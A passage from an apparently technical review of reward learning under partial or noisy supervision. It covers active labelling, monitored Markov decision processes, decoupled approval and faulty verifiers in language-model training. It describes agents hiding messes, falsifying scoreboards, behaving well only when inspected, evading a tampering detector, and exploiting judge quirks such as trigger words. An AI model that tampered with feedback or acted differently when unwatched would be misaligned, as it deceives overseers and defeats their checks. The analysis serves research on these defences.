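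| Random choice of labels | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Most divided answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Least probable attempts | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE came within about a point of full labelling for the smallest and largest models and within four points for the middle one. Training the 4B model with CARE took about 22 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 20.5 for random labelling and 29 for full labelling.

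CARE saves fewer labels than its 20% labelling rate suggests. Two passes through the problems at that rate take about 7,000 label requests, which could cover up to 40% of the problems if CARE rarely chose the same one twice. Wang and colleagues also measure success by the best version of the model during training, and finding that version takes further labelled problems that the budget doesn't count.

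### How much of CARE's lead comes from choosing labels

The comparison with random choice overstates the benefit of how CARE chooses labels. The random method trains on the majority answers to the other 80% of problems, including all the wrong answers, while CARE discards most of the doubtful answers. CARE would therefore have an advantage even if it chose its labels at random.

The row for the largest true gap helps separate the two effects, because that method chooses labels using the true gap but leaves the remaining wrong majorities in training. With the 8B model, it scored about 4 points higher than random choice, and CARE gained another 4 even though it had to estimate the gap. With the 1.7B model, choosing by the true gap gained nothing over random choice, so CARE's whole lead of almost 3 points must come from how it handled the unlabelled problems, or from combining that with its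 choice of labels. Random labels didn't help that model either while the wrong majorities stayed in training.

Wang and colleagues also trained the other methods on their labelled problems alone, which removes the wrong majority answers. These versions consistently beat the ones that kept the majority answers. On the mathematics tests with Qwen3 models, CARE beat most, but not all, of the label-only versions. Replacing CARE's second network with a random choice from the doubtful problems lowered its accuracy. Both comparisons suggest that the choice of which problems to label helps, though less than it appears to in the main table.

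The strongest evidence for CARE's selection comes from logic puzzles. With the 1.7B model, the team set the share of trusted problems to zero, so CARE trained only on the problems it had chosen to label. It averaged 21.0%, compared with 20.9% for full labelling and 6.4% for random labelling with majority answers. It also beat versions of the other methods that trained on labels alone. The reduction in labelling therefore came entirely from selection.

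All these results cover only mathematics and logic tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The team also set the share of trusted problems by hand for each model, which would be harder for a developer without thousands of labelled test questions.

### Where active labelling fails to beat random labelling

Simple uncertainty rules did poorly in the same table. Choosing the problems with the most divided answers did worse than random choice for two of the three models, and choosing the least probable attempts did worse for one. A rule based on disagreement favors problems on which all eight attempts differ, but probably none of those attempts is right, so a label gives the model nothing to reinforce. The rule also puts a problem near the bottom of the list when seven attempts agree on a wrong answer and one is correct, even though that problem has the largest possible gap.

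Results with human preferences are also mixed. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, choosing questions at random worked better on some tasks than choosing questions on which the predictors disagreed. One possible reason is that the predictors can disagree about two equally good clips. The person's answer is then nearly random and provides little information about the reward, except that the clips are close.

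Kong and Yang's method, which selects steps for labelling where plausible reward functions disagree, needed about a third as many labels as passive learning to find a nearly optimal policy in a small environment. Active labelling seems to work best when the uncertainty scores come from a predictor that is already fairly accurate on the task, or when the rule estimates what a label would change. Neither is likely at the start of training, when the predictor has seen few labels. Random labelling is hard to beat at that stage, and there is no evidence that an active rule's choices help until it beats random labelling with the same predictor and the same treatment of unlabelled episodes.

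Active rules also have a weakness that average accuracy doesn't reveal. They label few of the episodes about which the predictor is confidently wrong, such as those with the cleaning robot's hidden dirt. At an overall label rate of 1%, uniform labelling picks one in 100 of these episodes. If the hidden dirt looks routine, the best rule in the first table picks only one in 140, the rule proportional to e² picks one in 340, and a rule that labels only the most uncertain episodes picks none.

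CARE has a version of this problem because it requests labels only for problems that its first network classifies as unreliable. In each round, it doesn't check the majority answers it accepts, so if the network became overconfident about some type of problem, the new labels would not show this directly. If a tenth of the accepted answers were wrong, labeling 100 of those problems at random would estimate the error rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

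A reserve of uniform labels covers all these cases. If half the labels are assigned uniformly at random, every episode has at least half its ordinary chance of being labelled, whatever its uncertainty score. The hidden dirt would then take at most 200 occurrences on average to be labelled. Because the chances are known, the designers can also compute the corrected estimate, which they can't do with CARE's fixed cut-offs. The reserve matters more when the agent's own behaviour affects its uncertainty scores, since an agent that makes its episodes look routine would also be inspected less often.

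## When the agent can influence the proxy or the labelling

An agent that can change its proxies could ruin the scheme, because the reward predictor relies on them. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that the agent would have no reason to corrupt them. Its designers judge it by a reliable true reward, so corrupting a proxy gains it nothing. The agent would also lose information it needs, since the proxies are its only evidence of how well it did on unlabelled episodes. If a cleaning robot hides a mess under the rug, the user may look pleased, but the user's expression no longer shows whether the office is clean. For the same reason, Amodei and colleagues hoped the agent would be open with its user, since a well-informed user gives more useful proxy feedback.

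Suppose the robot is comparing two cleaning methods over 1,000 nights, ten of which end in a full inspection. It can learn which method works better from the user's reactions to all 1,000 nights if it leaves messes visible. But if it hides them, the user is happy every morning whichever method it used, and the robot can learn only from the ten inspections.

The argument holds for an agent that chooses its actions by their expected true reward and treats predictions as evidence of that reward. Even then, the claim that the agent would lose information by falsifying a display is weaker than the claim that it would gain nothing. An agent that remembers adding 100 points to the display can subtract them, and an agent that has finished learning no longer needs the display. Such agents gain nothing by falsifying it, but they also have little reason to keep it accurate for the designers. The argument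 also assumes that the agent can't deceive the inspector who supplies the true reward.

### A game with a false scoreboard

Most training methods don't produce an agent of that kind. They adjust a policy so that behaviour with high predicted reward becomes more common, whether or not the prediction is good evidence of the true reward. Amodei and colleagues proposed an Atari variant that shows the difference. In it, the agent can alter the displayed score without altering the real one.

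Suppose an agent wins 40% of its games when it plays normally, and the screen correctly shows which ones. It can also press a key that makes the screen show a win even when the agent loses. Pressing the key wastes time, so an agent that presses it wins only 30% of its games. An agent that plans for the true reward never presses the key.

Suppose the designers now train a policy on predicted reward, using a predictor that sees only the final screen, and keep refitting the predictor as uniform labels arrive. If the policy presses the key in half its games, the screen shows a win in 70% of all games, and half of those displayed wins are real. The most accurate possible predictor therefore predicts a reward of 0.5 for a displayed win and 0 for a displayed loss. The table shows the average reward that training would assign to each behaviour.

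| Behaviour | True reward | Predictor sees the screen only | Predictor sees the screen and the key press | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays normally | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Presses the key | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The screen-only predictor gives, on average, two and a half times as much reward for pressing the key as for playing normally, because the screen always shows a win after the key is pressed but shows one in only 40% of normal games. This ratio stays the same however often the policy presses the key. More labels can't change it, because the predictor has already learned everything its input allows. In accidental overoptimization, by contrast, fresh labels can eventually correct a flaw in the predictor.

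Designers can remove the incentive in two ways. They can give the predictor a record of the agent's actions, so that it can learn to ignore the screen after a key press, or they can use the corrected reward, which stays unbiased even when the predictor is fooled. The 2016 claim therefore describes a good solution to the semi-supervised problem, and simply filling in the missing rewards with predictions may not be one.

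### When the agent can tell which episodes will have labels

The correction has its own weak point. It assumes that the predictor's errors on labelled episodes are typical of its errors on the rest. If the draw depends on the episode, or the policy can anticipate it, the corrected estimate is off by

(1 − p) × (average of R − f on labelled episodes − average of R − f on unlabelled episodes)

Suppose a robot cleans properly when it expects an inspection, earning a true reward of 0.9, and otherwise hides the dirt, earning 0.3. The predictor can't detect hidden dirt, so it gives both kinds of episode 0.9. If 1% of episodes are labelled, the robot's average true reward is 0.306, but the corrected estimate is 0.9. Inspecting more nights under the same conditions would make the designers more confident in the wrong estimate.

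Training on corrected rewards can even teach this behaviour. If the policy can tell whether an episode is labelled, training favours whatever raises the prediction in unlabelled episodes, because the corrected reward there is just the prediction. It favours real cleaning in labelled episodes, where the true reward is multiplied by 1/p.

The simplest protection is to record every episode in full and randomly select which ones to label after they have ended, when the agent can no longer react. This works for written answers or computer games. It works less well when an inspector has to visit the office while the robot is there, or when inspections follow a timetable. A policy can also affect which of the selected cases get labelled. Suppose it locks half the rooms, and inspectors drop any room they can't enter. If the true reward averages 0.8 in open rooms and 0.2 in locked ones, the labels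 average 0.8, although the true average is 0.5. Giving every locked room the minimum score of 0 produces an estimate of 0.4, which is too low but removes the reward for locking doors.

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found that advanced language models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. Choosing which training episodes to label only after the model has acted still keeps labelled and unlabelled episodes comparable, because both look the same to the model while it acts. But this doesn't show how the model behaves in real use, where it may recognise that nobody is collecting labels. To estimate that, the designers would have to label some episodes from real use.

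### Monitored Markov decision processes

Often the designers can't draw labels at random, because feedback depends on where the agent is and who is watching. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formally models this situation. A Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning task, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how each action changes the state and what reward it earns. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward.

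At each step, the agent observes both states and chooses an action for each process. It then sees either the environment's reward or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable". The monitor's reward is often a penalty for being monitored. The agent tries to maximize the total of both rewards, including any it never sees.

In Parisi and colleagues' example, a household robot gets feedback from the homeowner and from sensors that don't cover every room. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it sees no penalty, and the floor may dry before the owner returns. The spill still counts against the robot, because the monitor affects only the feedback it sees. A penalty it learned while watched therefore also applies when nobody is watching. A reward model that takes the environment's state and action as input, but not the monitor's, can't learn that unwatched spills are acceptable. Its input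 should include whether the agent pressed a key, but not whether anyone was watching.

Treating ⊥ as a reward of 0 is dangerous. Suppose an agent can travel between places A and B, with a reward of 2 in one direction and −10 in the other, or between B and C, with rewards of 1 and −1. It can ask to be monitored on any step without penalty. The best policy moves between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip. But an agent that counts unseen rewards as 0 can ask for monitoring only on the step that earns 2, so a round trip between A and B appears to earn 2 when it actually loses 8.

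Parisi and colleagues tested several rules for handling ⊥ on a nine-cell grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping on a penalty cell, and −0.2 for each monitored step. In two versions, the agent could ask for monitoring at any step. In the hardest version, it had to switch the monitor on or off by pressing a button in one cell.

- An agent that treated ⊥ as 0 walked straight over the penalty cells without monitoring, and turned monitoring on only to collect the goal reward.
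- An agent that ignored every step with an unseen reward learned only about monitored behaviour. It kept paying for monitoring where it could request it, and moved at random when the button had left the monitor off.
- An agent that filled in unseen rewards with the average of those it had seen for the same state and action learned the best policy in all three versions.

The successful rule is a table-based form of the supervised reward learning that Amodei and colleagues suggested. Parisi and colleagues proved that it converges to the best policy under three main conditions. The agent must be able to reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other, every environment reward must be visible in some circumstances, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the correct reward or ⊥. The agent must also keep exploring enough to see all those rewards repeatedly.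 In noisy versions of the grid, an agent that always saw the rewards learned up to twice as fast.

### Why optimistic exploration fails

In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) use a corridor to illustrate the difficulty of seeing the rewards repeatedly. A small coin lies at the left end, next to the agent's starting cell, and a large coin lies at the right end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, and monitoring then reduces its reward. If the agent values future rewards enough, the best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button.

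An optimistic agent normally lowers its high initial estimates when it observes disappointing rewards. In the corridor, both coins start with the same high estimate, so the agent takes the nearer one, on the left. It doesn't observe the reward, so its estimate stays the same and it goes left again in the next episode. It never pushes the button, because pushing carries a penalty and its estimates for the coins are already high. A reward model doesn't help, because it never receives data about the coins.

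Krueger et al. and Schulze and Evans had found the same failure in settings where a single request reveals a reward. Here the agent may need a sequence of moves to make rewards visible. Adding other informative rewards doesn't solve the problem. If every empty cell has a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin, the optimistic agent still prefers the small coin, because taking it ends the penalties sooner.

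The proposed remedy is to have the agent explore regardless of the reward it expects. At each step t, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often and divides log t by N, the number of times it has tried that combination. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 1,000 if it has tried any combination fewer than seven times, and at step one million if it has tried any fewer than 14 times. It therefore keeps returning to neglected options, including the button, but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. The rule is proven to converge to the best policy when every reward is visible under some circumstances. Like the earlier proof, this one covers tasks small enough for the agent to count every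 state.

### Rewards the agent can never see

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does, perhaps because no inspector ever enters one of the rooms. Exploration then cannot reveal the best policy. For this case, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, cautiously assume that every reward the agent can never observe has its lowest possible value. The policy that does best under this assumption is called minimax-optimal.

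For example, an agent chooses between three doors. The right-hand door leads to a snake and the middle one to gold. The left-hand door leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The cautious policy takes the gold, even if the treasure is behind the left-hand door.

If the agent were pessimistic about every unseen reward from the beginning, it would never discover the ones it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen and otherwise acts optimistically. In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and tries to reveal new rewards. After n failed attempts to see a particular reward, it estimates that the chance of seeing it next time is at most

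1 − exp(−b/n)

where b is a constant that sets the level of confidence. With b = 3, the limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up. In the practical version, the number of observe episodes grows only as the logarithm of the total.

Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first bound on how many steps such an agent needs before it stays close to the minimax-optimal policy. The bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the hardest reward to observe is seen only one time in 20, the bound is 20 times as large as when the monitor always works. They also show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable in a simpler bandit setting.

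In experiments on 48 small benchmark tasks, the new method clearly beat the exploration rule from the corridor study on 43 and matched it on five. In another task, where the monitor worked only 5% of the time, telling the agent in advance how the monitor behaved reduced the steps it needed by about 30%. This second result is encouraging for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the designers usually know the labelling procedure because they run it.

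The tests of caution were easier than these results suggest. In the task with permanently hidden rewards, the hidden cells did have the worst possible reward, so assuming the worst was correct. If one had held a high reward, the same policy would have missed it. The older rule entered the hidden cells partly because its reward estimates began at random values. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the rule would eventually learn to avoid those cells if its estimates began low. They tuned their own method by hand for each environment.

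### Carrying predictions into unwatched places

A neural network can predict a reward it has never seen from similar rewards it has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) studied this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for pouring water on the floor. The room had more than 10^18 possible states, too many to list in a table.

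In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. This task is unsolvable under the table-based theory, because nothing rules out a different reward on the right. The robot still watered plants about equally well on both sides. The reward model had learned what dry plants look like, and they looked much the same in both halves.

Next, Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one reduced the robot's reward by 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. Its input encoded the two kinds of plant differently, but none of the rewards it observed depended on the difference. Finn and colleagues' reward regression had a similar weakness in environments without labels. More labels from the monitored half would never include a cactus, but labelling the whole room uniformly eventually would.

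Mohammedalamen and Bowling then tried a form of pessimism, training 500 reward models from different random starting points. The most cautious version repeatedly draws ten of the models and improves the policy according to the one that gives the policy the lowest value. This time the monitored half contained both cacti and ordinary plants, and the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar ones.

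The cautious robot watered ordinary plants somewhat more often than the robot with a single reward model, and most unfamiliar plants less often. The single-model robot already rarely watered most of the unfamiliar types, so the difference was large for only one type. The single-model robot watered that type about four times per episode (uncertainty range 0.8 to 8), and the cautious robot about a fifth as often. The experiment doesn't show that caution would have saved the cacti in the previous test, because this time the robot saw the penalty for watering them.

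In the journal version, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) explicitly assume that observed rewards are truthful. All the work on monitored processes described here relies on that assumption. The agent can influence whether it sees a reward, but not the value it sees.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses how to train an agent that can influence every channel of feedback. One example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Training might teach it to be more helpful, or to influence the user into giving higher ratings.

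An agent can learn from an overseer's approval, as in Christiano's approval-directed proposal, with scores that already account for an action's later consequences. If the overseer scores an action after the agent takes it, and the action changes how scores are recorded, the agent never gets an uncorrupted score for that action.

Decoupled approval breaks this link by sampling two actions. In situation s, the policy π independently draws an action a, which the agent carries out, and a query k, which it only asks about. The update changes the policy's parameters θ according to the score of the query:

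θ ← θ + α × (observed score of k) × (gradient of log π(k | s))

where α is the size of the step. Suppose tampering adds some amount c to whatever score the overseer gives. The amount depends on a, because a is what happened in the world, but not on k. The gradient of log π(k | s) averages to zero over the policy's own choices, since making some actions more likely must make others less likely. As c is independent of k, their product also averages to zero. On average, the update is therefore the same as it would be with honest scores.

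Suppose a robot cleans or tampers with equal probability. Cleaning has a true score of 1, and tampering has a true score of 0 but adds 10 to the next recorded score. If the overseer scores the executed action, cleaning averages 1 and tampering averages 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupling, half of all queries receive the extra 10, whichever action they concern. Queries about cleaning then average 6 and queries about tampering average 5, which preserves the true difference of 1, although the extra 10 still adds noise.

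An overseer could achieve the same thing by approving every action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait each time. With decoupled approval, the overseer can answer after the agent has acted.

### Testing decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks encodes each feedback score. An agent can therefore change its score by pushing a block. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then open a door to reach an apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

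| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
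| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained with decoupled policy gradients tampered no more often than the agent in the last row, which had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. But most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%. Decoupling then cut it to 6%. An agent that maximizes approval one step at a time has no incentive to seek out chances to tamper. The agent scored on its executed actions moved the blocks only when it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling would matter more in a task where opportunities to tamper lie along the best route.

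The second row shows the danger of relying on predictions of tampering. The detector was accurate on an agent that hadn't trained against it, stopping 98% of that agent's episodes. A new agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Decoupling does not depend on recognising tampering, although a detector could still add a useful penalty.

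Each result averages only two training runs, though for most methods the two runs' tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points. The approval scores came from a network that the researchers had already trained on the true rewards, so giving the agents excellent advice took almost no further effort.

### Where decoupling stops working

The proof requires tampering to shift the scores of all queries equally, but some actions could raise only their own score. In the robot example, suppose tampering persuades the overseer that tampering is good, which adds 10 to queries about tampering and nothing to queries about cleaning. If the policy tampers half the time, queries about tampering average 5 and queries about cleaning average 1, so training favours tampering again. If it tampers less than 10% of the time, queries about tampering average less than 1, so training makes tampering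 less likely. Decoupling can therefore still help when such actions are rare at the start. Uesato and colleagues suspected this but left a proof to future work.

The amount of feedback required is a more practical obstacle. Training took roughly 100 million steps, with a score at each one. At one second per score, a person would need more than three years without a break. Uesato and colleagues suggest semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a way to reduce this burden, but the predictor's inputs need care. Suppose the designers label a few queries and use a predictor for the rest. If the predictor estimates the score of the queried action k from only the situation and k, a tampering action can't favour itself by changing the predictor's input. If the predictor also uses proxies recorded after the agent has carried out action a, such as the user's reaction, those proxies describe a rather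 than k and can let tampering affect the training signal again.

Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder. An inspector can look at a room that the robot has cleaned, but when asked about an action the robot did not take, the inspector has to imagine what would have happened. The method assumes that these judgements are accurate.

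## When the labels themselves are wrong

Even a trusted procedure makes mistakes. Inspectors get tired, answer keys contain errors, and programs that check a language model's answers reject correct ones in an unexpected format. Some errors are random, such as when an inspector occasionally ticks the wrong box. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the episode was truly good or bad. Other errors depend on what the robot did, such as when an inspector never looks under the rug, and training can make these more common.

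### Random errors shrink the differences between policies

Suppose labels are pass or fail. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of truly bad episodes that the labeller passes, and b the false-negative rate, the share of truly good ones that the labeller fails. For a policy with a true pass rate of r,

average label = (1 − b) × r + a × (1 − r) = a + (1 − a − b) × r

When a + b is below 1, a policy with a higher true pass rate gets a higher average label, so the average labels still rank policies correctly. When a + b equals 1, the labels contain no information, and when it is above 1, they reverse the ranking.

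The errors do make policies harder to tell apart. If 20% of passes and 20% of failures are mislabelled, policies that pass 60% and 50% of episodes are labelled as passing 56% and 50% on average. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. For error rates a and b, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − a − b)². Kong and Yang's query bound likewise grows as the inverse square of the labeller's margin, which is half of 1 − a − b when the two error rates are equal.

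The factor of 2.8 applies when the pass rate is near one half. If a policy passes 95% of its episodes, 100 labels with a 20% error rate in each direction include about 19 false fails and 4 true ones. Measuring that policy's pass rate takes about ten times as many labels as it would without errors.

A neural network can also turn random errors into systematic ones by memorising a wrong label and applying it to every similar episode. This may be why true reward fell more noticeably in Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-n experiments when a quarter of the labels were corrupt.

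### Correcting for known error rates

Designers who know a and b can solve the equation above for r. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, do the same for each label, replacing it with

surrogate reward = (label − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a pass is 1 and a fail is 0. With 20% error each way, a pass counts as 1.33 and a fail as −0.33. A truly good episode then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and a truly bad one averages 0, so the surrogate is unbiased. Wang, Liu and Li proved that Q-learning with these rewards still converges to the best policy. Their upper limit on the experience it needs grows by the same factor of 1/(1 − a − b)². On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of a standard policy-gradient algorithm by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at 30%.

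The formula only subtracts a constant and scales up the result, so it can't change which policy scores best if every episode gets one label and the error rates are the same everywhere. The correction matters when episodes differ in length, because false positives on individual steps then reward the agent for prolonging the episode. It also matters when error rates differ between tasks, or when designers add the labels to other rewards.

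With three or more reward levels, even random errors can change the ranking of actions. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another always earns 0.5. If a sensor reads 1 as 0 in 60% of cases but always reads 0.5 correctly, the better action's observed reward averages 0.4, below the other's 0.5. The correction then uses a table of the probability of each observed reward given each true reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this approach to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

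Designers rarely know the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by collecting many rewards for the same action in the same situation and treating the consensus as the true reward. This works only if the true reward for that action in that situation never varies. An 80% pass rate could mean that the action always succeeds and the labeller wrongly fails it 20% of the time, or that the action succeeds 80% of the time and the labeller makes no mistakes.

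### Faulty checkers in language-model training

These problems also occur in RLVR, which once seemed to avoid them because a program checks the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such checks. Simple rules for comparing answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language models acting as judges usually err by accepting wrong ones. The table applies the formulas above to three checkers from the survey. The first two judged answers to MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and the third judged a different set of answers, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

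| Checker | False positives (a) | False negatives (b) | 1 − a − b | Approximate factor in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 2.9 |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how random errors affect GRPO training. In its simplified model, each answer to a problem is either good or bad. If 1 − a − b is positive, training drives the share of bad answers towards zero, and the size of 1 − a − b affects only how fast this happens. If it is negative, the share of bad answers rises towards one. The paper's experiments with a small model writing Python programs showed the same reversal at zero.

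The speed also depends on which kind of error is more common. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the labels, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is

(1 − a − b) / standard deviation of the labels

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the advantage with perfect labels is 4.6. A false-negative rate of 40% lowers it to 3.5, but a false-positive rate of 40% lowers it to 1.2, because false passes then far outnumber real ones. When the model succeeds 95% of the time, the advantage is 1.2 with the false negatives and 3.5 with the false positives. False positives therefore slow learning most on problems the model can barely solve, and false negatives slow the final improvements. In one of Rad and colleagues' experiments, where 1 − a − b was 0.3, the model scored 20.8% without errors, 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives. The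 formula would suggest that false positives do more harm here, since all these scores are low.

The prediction that noise only slows learning assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Real runs have a fixed budget and often such a penalty, and their results vary widely. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 when the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, though part of this may be because the training setup left out the usual limit on the size of each update.

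A separate experiment gives another reason to be cautious about the encouraging Qwen result. Random rewards raised a related Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so something else caused that gain. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. An improvement on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from its noisy labels. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

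Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added two corrections for verifier errors to GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction computes an unbiased surrogate reward from both error rates, while the forward correction needs only b, the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers. The forward correction gives every accepted answer a weight of b and every rejected answer a weight of b − 1. Suppose b = 0.2 and the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of a = 0.1. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training pushes the model away from wrong answers and correct answers have no effect, so the update points in the right direction. A different value of a would change only the size of the update.

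Cai and colleagues estimate b during training through "appeals", which send some rejected answers to a second, small language model. When the false rejections depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With a real rule-based checker, the gain was only 1 to 3 points. A rule-based checker with 10% false negatives loses little information, so a correction can recover little. On programming problems, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction for reward models raised one small model's score from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

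### Errors that depend on behaviour

All these corrections assume that error rates are the same for every policy. In the earlier example, an honest cleaning method truly passes 50% of the time and one that hides dirt truly passes 40%. Suppose the inspector is now the one who is fooled, missing 5% of the honest method's failures and half of the other's. With no false negatives, the average labels are 52.5% for the honest method and 70% for the one that hides dirt. The ranking is wrong because the two methods have different false-positive rates, even though a + b is far below 1 for both.

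The corrected estimate can't fix this, because it converges on the inspector's verdict. For the method that hides dirt, going from 100 labels to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 4.6 points to 0.46, but the estimate is still centred 30 points too high. Testing the predictor on held-out labels doesn't expose the problem either, because a predictor that copied all the inspector's mistakes would get a perfect score.

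The harm from such an error depends on whether the policy can find it. In experiments summarized by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a trigger word. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that was accepted only half the time did not cause this damage, presumably because solving the problem earned more reward. The loss in accuracy grew with the product of the trigger's advantage over other answers and how often the model used it at the start.

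Language-model judges have similar weaknesses. Some approve a response that consists of a single colon. In one training run, the judge favoured phrases that typically open an explanation, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger do less damage. In one experiment, incomplete program tests inflated the training reward by 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Wrong answer keys do more damage, even though the model can't change them. When experimenters replaced correct keys with the model's own typical mistakes, average accuracy on mathematics fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 with all of them wrong. The forward correction failed on these labels even when given the true error rates, and only rechecking the keys helped.

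### When no amount of data is enough

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn if the errors in its reward may depend on the situation in any way. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false, but if any reward can be false, the false one might instead be the reward for baking cakes.

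They proved that, without some assumption about the errors, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward R between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − R and the errors change so that the agent observes the same numbers. The agent must therefore behave identically in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

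Everitt and colleagues next assumed that only a few states give false rewards, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even under these moderate assumptions, an agent that plans for true reward and treats observed reward as evidence can have almost the largest possible regret. It settles on whichever observed value seems to indicate the highest true reward, and in the worst case that value comes from a corrupt state. This limits Amodei and colleagues' argument that such an agent has no reason to corrupt its proxies, because the agent may be unable to recognise false evidence even if it doesn't seek it out.

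The agent can avoid being misled by wrong labels if it learns about a state's reward while in a different state. Decoupled approval later applied the same separation to actions. Suppose at most q states distort the evaluations an agent receives in them. The agent can then learn a state's true reward by receiving an evaluation of it in one state known to be safe. It can also use evaluations received in more than 2q states, because the majority must be right. Everitt and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised reinforcement learning can provide a safe state, since designers can bring a robot back to the laboratory and evaluate carefully there.

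That conclusion applies to evaluations that the overseer makes correctly but that are corrupted before they reach the agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling the overseer's own misjudgements probably requires other assumptions. For example, an inspector who didn't look under the rug will make the same mistake in the laboratory.

When the agent can't get evaluations from elsewhere, it can optimize less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and at least 32 states have an observed reward above 0.968. The agent then has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. This simple version requires an agent that can stay in whichever state it picks. Everitt and colleagues also define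 a general version, but they call it unsuitable for practical use because it would have to evaluate every possible policy.

### Do trained models mislead their evaluators?

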